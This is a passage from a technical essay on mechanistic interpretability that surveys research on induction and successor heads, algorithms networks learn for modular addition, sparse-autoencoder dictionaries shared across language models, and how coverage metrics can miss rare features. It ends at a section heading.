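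The second head is called an induction head. It works for any tokens, including combinations that never occurred in the training data. A normal transformer with only one layer can't have one, because the second head needs the first head's output.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by a test. The model reads a random sequence of tokens twice, and a head qualifies if it attends to the token that came next the first time and raises that token's score. The sequence is random so that the model can't rely on familiar phrases.

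Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text, measured as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, so the longer context made the correct token about 1.5 times as probable (e^0.4). The final value was similar for small and large models.

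To test whether induction heads cause this improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head's keys could include the previous token directly. One-layer models, which hadn't shown the improvement before, then did. Removing induction heads from small models without ordinary neurons also eliminated almost all of the benefit of context. They didn't remove heads from their largest models, so the evidence there is mostly that induction heads form at the same time as the improvement.

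*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a test on somewhat larger models. Removing all induction heads reduced next-token prediction on artificial sequences to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but still did better than chance, so it may have another way to solve part of the task. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

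Induction heads may recur reliably because they are easy to learn. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer and proved that training could change its weights only within a 19-dimensional space. In their experiments, three of these dimensions accounted for the formation of the induction head.

However, two networks can both pass the test for induction heads with different circuits. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2. In the example, an earlier head would find the previous "blue" and copy its position, 1, to the current token. The induction head would then move one position forward and attend to position 2. The prediction would be the same, but a catalogue entry that described the earlier head as copying the previous token would be wrong for this version.

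Some induction heads also do more than the test measures. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the test for copying random tokens. When the same sentence appeared in English, French and German, the head also attended to the word in the earlier version that corresponded to the next word of the translation.

### Successor heads

A successor head raises the score of the next item in an ordered list, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "third" after "second". *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

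The test for a successor head uses the model's weights and needs no text. It runs a token such as "Monday" through the model's first layer of neurons and then one attention head, and calculates how the result would change the output scores. The head passes for that token if "Tuesday" gets a higher score than any other day. A head that passes for more than half of the tokens in eight lists, including numbers, months and letters, counts as a successor head.

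Gould and colleagues also looked for the features that these heads use. They trained 100 SAEs on Pythia-1.4B and averaged the results, which should reduce the effect of any one seed. They found ten features that correspond to the last digit of a number. The feature for 2, for example, is present in "2", "32" and "172", but also in "second" and "February". A simple classifier trained only on numerals gave the right last digit for 94 of 102 words and letters from the other lists.

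Editing these features can change the head's output. Removing the feature for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head produce "eighth". Replacing a digit with a larger one worked in 89% of cases for the numbers from 20 to 29, but in only 53% for months. It didn't work for days or letters, and replacing a digit with a smaller one mostly failed. The ten features therefore explain only part of what the head does.

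On ordinary text, the head also helps Pythia-1.4B complete acronyms, for instance by attending to "Defense" when the next token is "OSD". Predicting successors accounted for only about 38% of the head's total contribution to reducing the model's errors. Someone who found this head with the successor test and then removed it would also make the model worse at predicting acronyms.

### Heads that change jobs

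Attention heads can also swap roles during training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in Pythia models at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. One task, which Sun and Toneva also used for real language models, was to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

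At the end of training, the circuit for this task has three steps:

- Induction heads, and in most of the models "duplicate-token" heads, detect that "John" has appeared twice.
- "S-inhibition" heads use this information to direct the next heads away from "John".
- "Name-mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while "copy suppression" heads lower the score of "John".

In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance on the task remained stable. The model's main successor head also lost its role late in training, while a head in another layer became more of one.

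Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the three steps survived these changes. For each step, they removed the connections from the relevant heads and compared the damage with that from removing all connections that could affect the same part of the circuit. The relevant heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the total effect, and more than 70% in the last step. These shares changed little once the circuit had formed, and were also high in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

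The algorithm persisted even though the heads implementing it changed. A catalogue that listed where the name-mover heads are would soon be out of date, even for the same model, but one that described how to test for them would still work.

All of these models belong to one family and were trained on the same data. In GPT-2, copy suppression heads lower the score of the correct name and make the model worse at the task, whereas in Pythia they lower the score of the wrong name and help. This may be one reason Sun and Toneva's measure showed little similarity between the two families. Tigges and colleagues also warn that more complex tasks might allow more varied algorithms.

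### The clock and the pizza

On very small tasks, researchers can work out almost the whole algorithm a network uses, so they can compare networks in much more detail. A popular example is modular addition, where numbers start again at 0 after reaching a fixed limit. On a clock numbered 0 to 11, 7 + 9 = 4.

Many networks trained on this task place the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 9 is at 270 degrees. The network stores each angle as a pair of coordinates, its cosine and sine:

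7 → (−0.87, −0.5)

9 → (0, −1)

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, describe two ways to get from these points to the answer. The clock algorithm, which earlier researchers had discovered, adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

x = (−0.87)(0) − (−0.5)(−1) = −0.5

y = (−0.5)(0) + (−0.87)(−1) = 0.87

The result, (−0.5, 0.87), is at 120 degrees, which is the position of 4.

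The pizza algorithm instead averages the two points, which gives (−0.43, −0.75), a point inside the circle at 240 degrees. The numbers 1 and 3 also add up to 4, and their average is on the opposite side, at 60 degrees. All pairs that add up to 4 have averages on this line through the centre, and every other answer has its own line. The network only has to determine which line the average is on, or which slice of the pizza if the calculation is imprecise.

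It can do this by doubling the angle, since 2 × 60 and 2 × 240 both lead to 120 degrees. One way to do so approximately uses only sums and absolute values. With x = −0.43 and y = −0.75,

u = |x| − |y| = −0.32

v = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2 = 0.61.

The point (u, v) is at about 117 degrees, and the nearest number is again 4. The networks use more complicated versions of this calculation.

The clock algorithm has to multiply information from one number by information from the other, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

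They also make different errors. The pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8. Both pairs have their average at the centre, even though their sums are 8 and 10. To avoid this problem, a network can use several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

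Zhong and colleagues trained their networks on the numbers from 0 to 58. A pizza network was right 32.8% of the time when they kept only one circle, and 91.4% of the time when they kept three. A clock network with three circles made no errors.

Which algorithm a network learns depends on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied how much a transformer could use attention, from not at all to normally. Networks with little attention mostly learned the pizza algorithm and those with more learned the clock, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the clock. Some networks seemed to combine the two.

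Even on a task this simple, the two algorithms that researchers understood best described only a minority of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left mostly unexplained.

### Shuffling cards

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. Shuffles of five cards also form a group, because two shuffles in a row have the same effect as a single shuffle.

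In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed an algorithm that would work for any finite group. Roughly, the network represents each operation as a matrix and combines two operations by multiplying their matrices. The clock is a special case, since adding an angle is the same as multiplying by a rotation matrix. Most groups have several suitable sets of matrices, just as modular addition has several possible circles.

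Chughtai and colleagues found that their networks consistently used this algorithm, but that the choice of matrices and the order in which the networks learned them were arbitrary. They called this mixed evidence for universality.

This would be quite a good result for a catalogue. FLIRT has a list of candidate library functions and checks which of them a program contains. A researcher could do the same with a new network trained on addition with 59 numbers, because there are only 29 different circles to test for.

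But researchers disagree about whether the networks use this algorithm. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), Stander and colleagues (2023) trained networks on shuffles under identical conditions and found circuits that use cosets instead. A coset is a certain kind of subset of a group, such as all shuffles that move the first card to third place. If different neurons recognise different cosets that contain the answer, the network can combine these cosets to find it.

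The conflicting results here come from how the researchers interpreted the networks, since the training conditions were the same. Two analysts who disagree about the algorithm in one network are unlikely to agree on whether a second network has it too.

### One algorithm behind the variants?

McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks use versions of a single algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem says that a number's remainders can be enough to identify it. For 7 + 9 on a clock with 12 numbers, the answer has remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 0 when divided by 4:

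{1, 4, 7, 10} and {0, 4, 8}

Each of these sets is a coset, and the only number in both is 4.

This doesn't work for 59 numbers because 59 is prime, so there are no smaller divisors to use. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets, which are numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. One of the circles in Zhong and colleagues' pizza network places the numbers in the order 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on, while another places them in the order 0, 20, 40, 1 and so on. The five numbers closest to 0, including 0 itself, are then

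{45, 52, 0, 7, 14} and {19, 39, 0, 20, 40}.

Again, only one number is in both sets. A neuron that responds to one part of a circle narrows down the answer, and neurons for several circles together identify it.

This requires surprisingly few circles. McCracken and colleagues assume that each neuron's response rises and falls like a wave around one circle, and that the network picks its circles at random. They prove that the correct answer beats every other answer by more than a fraction δ of the maximum score, with probability at least ρ, if the number of circles m satisfies

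m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the number of possible answers. For n = 59, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 4.6, so five circles are enough. For 590 numbers, seven are enough. In their experiments, the number of circles in clock networks, pizza networks and ordinary networks without attention did grow roughly with the logarithm of n.

They also show that neurons from all three types of network look alike when the numbers are listed in the order of each neuron's circle. The theory depends on this wave-like response, and McCracken and colleagues report finding it across many designs and training settings. The networks that Zhong and colleagues couldn't describe with circles seem like the hardest test of the theory.

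If McCracken and colleagues are right, it is still true that clock and pizza networks calculate differently. The answer to whether two networks use the same algorithm depends on the description:

| Description | Do two networks agree? |
|---|---|
| which circles they use | often not, even with the same design |
| how they combine the two numbers | only if both use the clock or both use the pizza |
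| they narrow down the answer with approximate cosets | yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| they add numbers modulo 59 | yes, by definition |

McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures, producing quite different machine code. FLIRT would need a separate signature for each version, although an analyst could reasonably give them all the same name.

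More abstract descriptions apply to more networks but predict less about each one. If we know that a network uses the pizza algorithm, we can predict that it will have trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle, but we can't predict this if we know only that it uses approximate cosets. Sun and Toneva's interpretive equivalence involves the same trade-off. For a catalogue, the best level of description is probably the most abstract one that still predicts the behaviour the researcher cares about.

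### Comparing numbers in different model families

Larger language models can also use different circuits for the same simple arithmetic task. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, examines how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare two numbers. Qwen models had very similar circuits, in which a few attention heads write the relevant information. In other model families, this information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components.

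Circuits for the sentences about John and Mary also differed more between model families than within them. Induction and successor heads appear in several families, but the tests for them check what a single head does, not how the rest of the circuit works.

### Is it even one circuit?

These comparisons all assume that a network has a particular circuit for a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests whether the same parts of a network are important for different examples of a task, and whether those parts matter more for that task than for others. It covers five language models and six tasks, including addition, logic, school science questions and the sentences about John and Mary.

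For each of 1,000 prompts, they estimated how much each part of the model affected the answer and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit then consisted of all parts that were in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts. They did this once with large components, meaning attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the layers of ordinary neurons between attention layers), and once with individual neurons. They also used two methods of estimating importance, which is why the results below are ranges:

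| | Large components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's top 10% that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 78% to 89% | 4% to 5% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 to 5.4 points | 27 to 29 points |

The same large components mattered for most prompts, but removing the circuit for one task damaged the other tasks about as much as that one. Removing a task's neurons mostly damaged that task, though few of the important neurons were the same from one prompt to the next. The 4% to 5% is still more than chance, because if the top 10% were chosen at random for each prompt, a neuron would be in it for about 100 of the 1,000 prompts and almost never for 500.

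In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of SAE latents were about as specific as those made of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

The choice of method also had a large effect. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of large components had an average overlap of only 0.23, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). With the method that found more consistent circuits, even circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Researchers who used a different method on each network could easily conclude that the networks have different circuits when only the methods differ.

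Li and Subramani's results also weaken some earlier evidence for shared algorithms. They cite Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary also belonged to its circuit for a task about coloured objects. This could mean that the model uses the same algorithm for both tasks, or just that it needs these heads for almost everything. To tell which, researchers have to check whether the model also uses them for unrelated tasks.

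A circuit that serves several tasks can still be useful in a catalogue, just as an analyst who recognises a general-purpose library function knows what it does. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were whole MLP blocks, each containing thousands of neurons, and three were attention heads. Li and Subramani reported some findings about the heads, including that one mostly attends to the start of the text, but left the MLP blocks to future work.

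## Can one dictionary of features be reused across models?

Several small language models can share one dictionary of latents that describes each of them almost as well as an SAE trained for that model alone. Researchers can connect a new model to the finished dictionary in about an hour. A feature's label often stays accurate across models, but changing the feature affects each model's output in partly different ways.

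In most searches for recurring features, researchers train a separate SAE on each network and look for matches afterwards, so differences between the SAEs can hide similarities between the networks. Training a shared dictionary on several models at once avoids this problem. The models then share one set of latents, so latent 500 in one model corresponds to latent 500 in the others.

### Crosscoders

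An ordinary SAE describes activations at one place in one network. A crosscoder uses the same latents for several layers or several models. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) presented the design as preliminary work at the AI company Anthropic.

Suppose that two models process the same text and have activations a and b. The crosscoder computes one activation for each latent from both:

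fᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ · a + vᵢ · b + cᵢ)

Here uᵢ and vᵢ are learned weights and cᵢ is an offset. The crosscoder then rebuilds the two sets of activations, using a different direction for each model (apart from constant offsets):

â = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + …

b̂ = f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + …

Training minimises

|a − â|² + |b − b̂|² + Σ fᵢ (|pᵢ| + |qᵢ|)

The last term penalises long directions. If latent i doesn't help rebuild b, qᵢ shrinks towards zero, so the lengths of pᵢ and qᵢ show whether both models use the latent.

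The directions pᵢ and qᵢ can be completely different, so it doesn't matter if one model's activations are rotated relative to the other's. Lindsey and colleagues treat two models' features as the same if they are active on the same inputs, regardless of what the features do afterwards.

Researchers have mostly used crosscoders on closely related models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), for example, aligns features across snapshots of one model during its training. For fine-tuned models, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use a simpler method in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They take an SAE trained before the fine-tuning and continue training it to follow the changes. This would also be a natural way to update a catalogue of features.

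A latent that a crosscoder assigns to only one model is hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that such latents tend to activate often and respond to several unrelated things, so they are weak evidence that the other model lacks a particular feature.

The basic crosscoder isn't well suited to use as a library, because it always needs the activations of both models. To examine model b, an analyst would also have to run model a on the same text, and adding a third model would mean retraining the crosscoder.

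### Universal Sparse Autoencoders

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each model its own encoder, so one model's activations are enough to compute the latents. They used three image networks with different training: ViT learned to classify pictures, SigLIP learned to match pictures with text, and DinoV2 learned from different views of the same pictures. Each training step works as follows:

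- Choose one of the three networks at random and encode its activations on a batch of pictures, keeping only the most active of 6,144 latents.
- Use these latents to rebuild the activations of all three networks on the same pictures.
- Add up the three errors and adjust the chosen network's encoder and decoder.

Training favours shared latents because a shared latent can reduce all three reconstruction errors, while a latent that helps to reconstruct only ViT reduces just one.

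More than 1,000 latents were active about equally often in all three networks, but not necessarily on the same pictures. When a latent was active in one network, it was also active at the same place in the other two 27% to 34% of the time on average, depending on the network. For roughly the 100 most important latents, the share was 50% to 80%. Some latents were active only in DinoV2, including several for converging lines and tilted views.

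Only 23% to 38% of the universal latents had a counterpart in an SAE trained on one of the networks alone, even at a fairly low cosine similarity threshold of 0.5. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that joint training finds features that separate training may miss. But two ordinary SAEs trained with different seeds also have many latents that don't match, so joint training may explain only part of the difference.

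### SharedSAE

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) presents a single dictionary shared by four language models from different developers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The dictionary has 32,768 latents and covers one layer in each model, about 85% of the way through.

The models have different tokenizers, so their activations don't line up token by token. One tokenizer may encode "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Ognev and colleagues extend each model's span of tokens until all four spans contain the same text, then use the activations at the last token of each span. Usually one token per model is enough. They collected about 4 million such positions from English web pages.

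Each model has its own encoder, which gives a list of latent activations aₘ. SharedSAE chooses the 128 latents with the highest total in

a₁/|a₁| + a₂/|a₂| + a₃/|a₃| + a₄/|a₄|

and sets the others to zero in all four models. Dividing by the length |aₘ| matters because the typical size of the activations differs between the models by a factor of about 1,000. When Ognev and colleagues left this step out of an earlier version, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total.

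The latents of each model then have to rebuild that model's activations and those of the other three. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model, rather than the total, determines which latents are used. This prepares the encoders for normal use, when an analyst has only one model to examine.

The table compares SharedSAE with other designs on the same four models. The second column shows the average share of the variation in activations that each design reproduces. For the third column, Ognev and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. A score of 1 means the model predicted text as well as it did with its original activations, and 0 means it did no better than with the average activation inserted everywhere.

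| Design | Variance explained | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.831 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.957 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.925 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.882 |

SharedSAE comes close to the separate SAEs on both measures. Its lead over the other shared designs is less certain, because its developers ran the comparison themselves and had to adapt the universal SAE from images to text.

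### How much of the dictionary the models share

Each of the four models used the same 10,776 latents (33% of the total) on at least 0.1% of tokens. Another 2,794 latents reached this threshold in one, two or three models, and the rest did not reach it in any. So of the latents that reached the threshold in at least one model, 79% reached it in all four.

Some latents seemed specific to one model only because the sample was small. Ognev and colleagues found 1,397 apparently model-specific latents in 20,000 tokens, but only 305 still qualified in 100,000 tokens. They closely examined 66 latents that were common in one model and had little or no measurable correlation with the others. Only 24 of these responded in a single model, which was Gemma for 21 of them.

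The overlap on a single token is smaller. When each model's encoder selected 128 latents independently, an average of 59 were common to all four. These 59 alone explained 0.725 of the variance, compared with 0.803 for all 128.

The activations of a shared latent had a median correlation of 0.79 across models. The best matches between separately trained SAEs reached only 0.43. Two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model with different seeds reached 0.77. Joint training therefore seems to remove much of the mismatch that comes from training SAEs separately.

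But training directly rewards latents that work in several models, so the high correlation isn't independent evidence that the models have the same features. In an earlier version, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70 when one model's latents no longer had to reconstruct the other models' activations. An encoder might also extract information that a model's activations contain but the model never uses. To rule this out, researchers have to change the latent and observe the model's output.

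### Adding a model to a finished dictionary

To add a model, Ognev and colleagues keep everything they trained for the original models fixed and train only a new encoder and decoder. The new model processes the same text as the original models, and the latents they selected at each position serve as a guide. In half of the steps, the new model's encoder selects latents without this guide.

The dictionary's numbered latents keep their meanings in the new model, but each needs a new direction, because a direction from another model would be meaningless there.

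They tested this by leaving out each of the four models in turn, training a dictionary on the other three and then adding the missing one. They also added three further models to the full dictionary:

| Added model | Variance explained, relative to its own SAE |
|---|---|
| Each original model, left out of the first training | 97% to 98% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, which has a partly different architecture | 97% |
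| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a fine-tuned version of an original model | 101% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B, from a different developer | 101% |

Latent 500 could have changed meaning even if reconstruction was good, so Ognev and colleagues also compared when the latents were active. For the models they had left out, the median correlation with the original models was 0.785, the same as among models trained together. For the three further models, they examined six latents with known meanings, such as positive judgements and hypothetical statements. The correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.99 and were lowest for a latent about programming.

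These results are encouraging, but all the models had 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the text was English. Ognev and colleagues also note that the results depend on the choice of layer.

### Translating activations between models

Researchers can also leave an existing SAE unchanged and translate another model's activations for it. Suppose a matrix T turns model A's activations into model B's, so that b ≈ Ta. If A represents a feature by the direction d, its counterpart in B should be Td, because T(f·d) = f·(Td) for any feature strength f. Adding Td to B's activations should then have the same effect as adding d to A's. To detect the feature in B with A's SAE, researchers need a map in the other direction, from B's activations to A's.

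*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) uses such maps to transfer features between language models. Stitching usually requires a separate map for each pair of models, fitted on text that both have processed. Connecting every pair among ten models in both directions would take 90 maps.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) reduces this to one encoder and one decoder per model. The encoders translate activations into a common list of 3,072 numbers, and the decoders translate back. Translating from model A to model B takes A's encoder and then B's decoder. By contrast, Kim and colleagues describe earlier translation methods, including *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), as often limited to final embeddings or to a fixed set of models.

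The common space was trained on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, then frozen before OLMo-2-7B was added. The test of the connection was to take OLMo's translated activation for one text and find the activation for the same text among 3,600 from another model. With 10,000 positions of unlabelled training text, the match was correct 99.6% of the time. With 3,000, it was correct about 89% of the time.

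However, these models had already passed a compatibility test. Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map between Llama and each of nine candidates, and rejected five because the map found the right text less than 5% of the time. For the other four, it did so at least 98.6% of the time. Gemma-3-4B was among the rejected models, although Ognev and colleagues had little trouble with the smaller Gemma-3-1B at a later layer. So a model may fail the test because of the choice of layer or the use of a linear map, and not because it lacks shared features.

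The approaches need quite different data from a new model:

| Approach | What a new model needs |
|---|---|
| Crosscoder or universal SAE | training together with the other models |
| SharedSAE | about 4 million text positions and the latents the original models selected there |
| Stitching | matched text for every model it should connect to |
| Common space of Kim and colleagues | 10,000 to 100,000 text positions and the original models' activations there |

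Kim and colleagues also trained an SAE on the common space. On the same text, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active latents, even when one of the two was OLMo, which wasn't in the SAE's training data. But replacing a model's activations with this SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.19 to 0.40, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for an SAE trained on that model alone.

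### Do labels carry over?

Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 shared latents and had a language model label each one from the texts that activated it most. They then scored how clearly each label identified its latent in each of the four models. About 11% of the scores reached 0.9 out of 1, compared with 4% to 10% for separate SAEs. So most latents lack a clear automatic label in either case, and sharing the dictionary doesn't seem to make this worse.

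Labels that were clear in at least one model had an average clarity of 0.85 across all four. This average includes the model in which the label was clear, so it somewhat overstates how well labels carry over. In another test, Ognev and colleagues wrote a separate label for each latent from each model's examples, then compared the labels. The four labels described the same concept for 88 of 90 latents, but most of the 90 came from a pool selected partly for similar activations across models.

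Kim and colleagues tested whether probes trained on the four original models would work on OLMo without any changes. Probes are simple classifiers that use a model's activations to detect a property of the text, such as toxicity. Given one text with the property and one without, the probes ranked the text with the property higher about 96% of the time on OLMo, roughly as often as on the original models. For bias, the figure fell from at least 96% on the original models to 85% on OLMo.

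Translation can also work well on average but fail completely in a particular case. Kim and colleagues translated activations for a tool that describes Qwen2.5-7B's activations in words, then tried to identify the type of text from these descriptions. For texts in the sentiment category, this worked 92% to 98% of the time with the four original models but only 6% with OLMo. A probe could still detect sentiment in OLMo's activations, so the information was probably lost in the translation or the description.

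### Do effects carry over?

Researchers steer a model by adding a feature's direction to its activations as it generates text. Ognev and colleagues steered each of the four models with 12 shared latents, using that model's own direction for each latent. Language models then judged whether the concept appeared, without being told which texts had been steered.

When the addition was as large as a typical strong activation, the share of texts with the concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points. Doubling the addition raised the share by 30 to 42 points but made the texts much less coherent. Random latents of the same strength changed the share by at most 4 points. A latent for geological layers worked in all four models, and latents for religion, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. Latents for month names and citation years didn't work in any model, so a latent that detects a word doesn't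 necessarily make the model write it.

The latents' effects on individual tokens were less similar. For 280 latents, Ognev and colleagues compared the 30 tokens whose scores rose most when they added the latent. The median overlap between models was 0.19, while mismatched latents had no overlap. This measure probably understates the similarity, because it doesn't count translations as matches. One latent, for example, promoted English geological terms in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3. Ognev and colleagues still conclude that the models use the shared latents in partly different ways.

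The steering experiments cover only the four models that Ognev and colleagues trained together. For the models they added later, they report only on reconstruction and when the latents are active. It is therefore unclear whether a known effect would carry over to a new model, as a researcher using a catalogue would want.

Kim and colleagues translated an activation from the middle of one model and put it into a second model, whose upper layers then predicted the next token. The prediction matched the second model's normal one 72% to 88% of the time, whereas the two models on their own agreed 59% to 67% of the time. However, they replaced only the activation at the last token, so the second model could still use its own activations for all the earlier text. The result therefore doesn't show that the translation preserved everything needed for the prediction.

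### What an entry could contain

None of these projects has published a catalogue with a standard entry format, so the format below is a proposal based on their experiments. The example, latent 8319 from an early version of SharedSAE, responds to the word "free". Its 15 strongest activations were at the same places in all four models.

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | version of the dictionary, and the models and layers tested |
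| Test inputs | the 15 passages, plus 50 passages with related words such as "freedom" or "costless" |
| Expected activations | strong at "free" in the 15 passages, close to zero in the other 50 |
| Expected effect | average change in next-token scores after setting the latent to zero, for each model tested |
| Label | the word "free" |
| Known failures | models, languages or meanings of the word for which a test failed |

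To find out whether this entry applies to a new model, a researcher first trains an encoder and decoder that connect the model to the dictionary, then runs the model on the 15 passages and checks latent 8319.

The latent was active on about 50 of every 100,000 tokens. An unrelated latent that is equally rare would be active at two or more of the 15 places with a probability of about

(15 · 14 / 2) · 0.0005² ≈ 0.000026,

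or 1 in 38,000. This is convincing because the entry specifies which latent to check. If the researcher searched all 32,768 latents for the best match, about one would pass by accident.

The 50 comparison passages help rule out latents that are related but not the same. A latent for prices in general might be active in many of the 15 passages, but it should also respond to "costless". If latent 8319 is active in 14 of the 15 passages and none of the other 50, the researcher can reuse the label.

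The last step is to set the latent to zero in the new model and compare the change in next-token scores with the change recorded in the entry. Suppose zeroing the latent lowers the score of "charge" after "free of" in the original models but has no effect in the new one. The researcher should keep the label, record the failed test and not rely on the latent to change the new model's behaviour.

### The cost of a match

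IDA can apply a signature file without running the program or training anything. Connecting a model to SharedSAE, by contrast, requires running it on about 4 million text positions and then training for 45 to 67 minutes on one graphics processor. For a model with 2,048 activations per layer, the new encoder and decoder contain about

2 · 32,768 · 2,048 ≈ 134 million

numbers, as many as a separate SAE of the same size.

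This covers only one layer. Qwen3.5-2B has 24, so connecting all of them would take about 27 hours at the same speed, after someone had built a shared dictionary for each layer. Crosscoders might reduce the number of entries, since one latent can cover several layers. But in an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder took about twice as much training compute as separate SAEs to reach the same evaluation loss, at least when the amount of compute was large.

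A shared dictionary therefore saves little computation compared with training a new SAE, but it saves researchers the work of labelling the latents and designing tests for them. Checking the effect of every latent would still take millions of runs of the new model, so testing only the latents a researcher intends to rely on would be more practical.

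## What would a feature library leave unexplained, and would that include what matters for safety?

If signatures name 9,900 of a program's 10,000 functions, the analyst can still locate and read the other 100. But if a feature dictionary explains 80% of the variance in a layer's activations, the other 20% is a list of numbers for each token, and nobody knows how many features it contains. Some of what matters for safety may be in that remainder, but some of the clearest evidence about safety involves features that researchers did find and that a feature library would probably list.

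### An error has no entries

Suppose a layer has only three activations. On some token they are (6, 2, 3), and the dictionary rebuilds them as (6, 2, 0). The error is (0, 0, 3), which accounts for 9/49, or about 18%, of the activations' squared length.

Suppose the dictionary's reconstruction error on one token is (0, 0, 3). The dictionary may lack one feature with direction (0, 0, 1), or two features that contribute (0, 2, 1.5) and (0, −2, 1.5), which add up to the same error. Or it may have the right latent but have failed to activate it on this token. The error is the same in all three cases, so researchers can't identify the missing features from it.

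The analyst's 100 functions may contain inlined library code that no signature matched, but the analyst will come across it when reading them.

### What the coverage figures measure

If x is a layer's activations, x̂ the dictionary's reconstruction and μ the average activation, then

variance explained = 1 − E|x − x̂|² / E|x − μ|²

where E is the average over all tokens. A feature that is active on a share p of tokens, always with strength s, contributes p(1 − p)s² to the total variance. Rare features therefore hardly count. Take a network with 1,000 independent features of strength 1, in perpendicular directions:

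| Features | Each active on | Total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 common ones | 10% of tokens | 9.00 |
| 900 rare ones | 0.01% of tokens | 0.09 |

A dictionary that contained only the common features would explain 99% of the variance and lack 90% of the features.

The figure can also overstate what is missing. If a dictionary had every feature but made all of them 10% too weak, it would leave 1% of the squared length unexplained even though no feature was missing. This happens to some extent in practice. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that reconstructions from one widely used set of SAEs were about 10% shorter than the real activations.

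Loss recovered is the kind of prediction score that Ognev and colleagues reported for SharedSAE:

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the layer's activations, and L₀ is its loss when something uninformative replaces them, such as the average activation. If these are 2.0, 2.3 and 8.0, the dictionary recovers 5.7/6 = 95% of the loss. Even at 95%, the 0.3 rise in loss lowers the (geometric) average probability of the correct token by about a quarter.

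Loss recovered also barely changes when a rare feature is missing. Suppose a missing feature matters for one token in 100,000, and its absence adds 10 to the loss on that token, which is a huge error. The average loss rises by 0.0001, and the score falls by less than 0.002 percentage points. A dictionary could therefore have an excellent score but no features that explain a dangerous behaviour occurring on one token in 100,000.

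The two measures can also differ a lot for the same dictionary, as they did for SharedSAE (0.803 and 0.957). Neither gives the share of features that the dictionary contains.

### The missing boroughs
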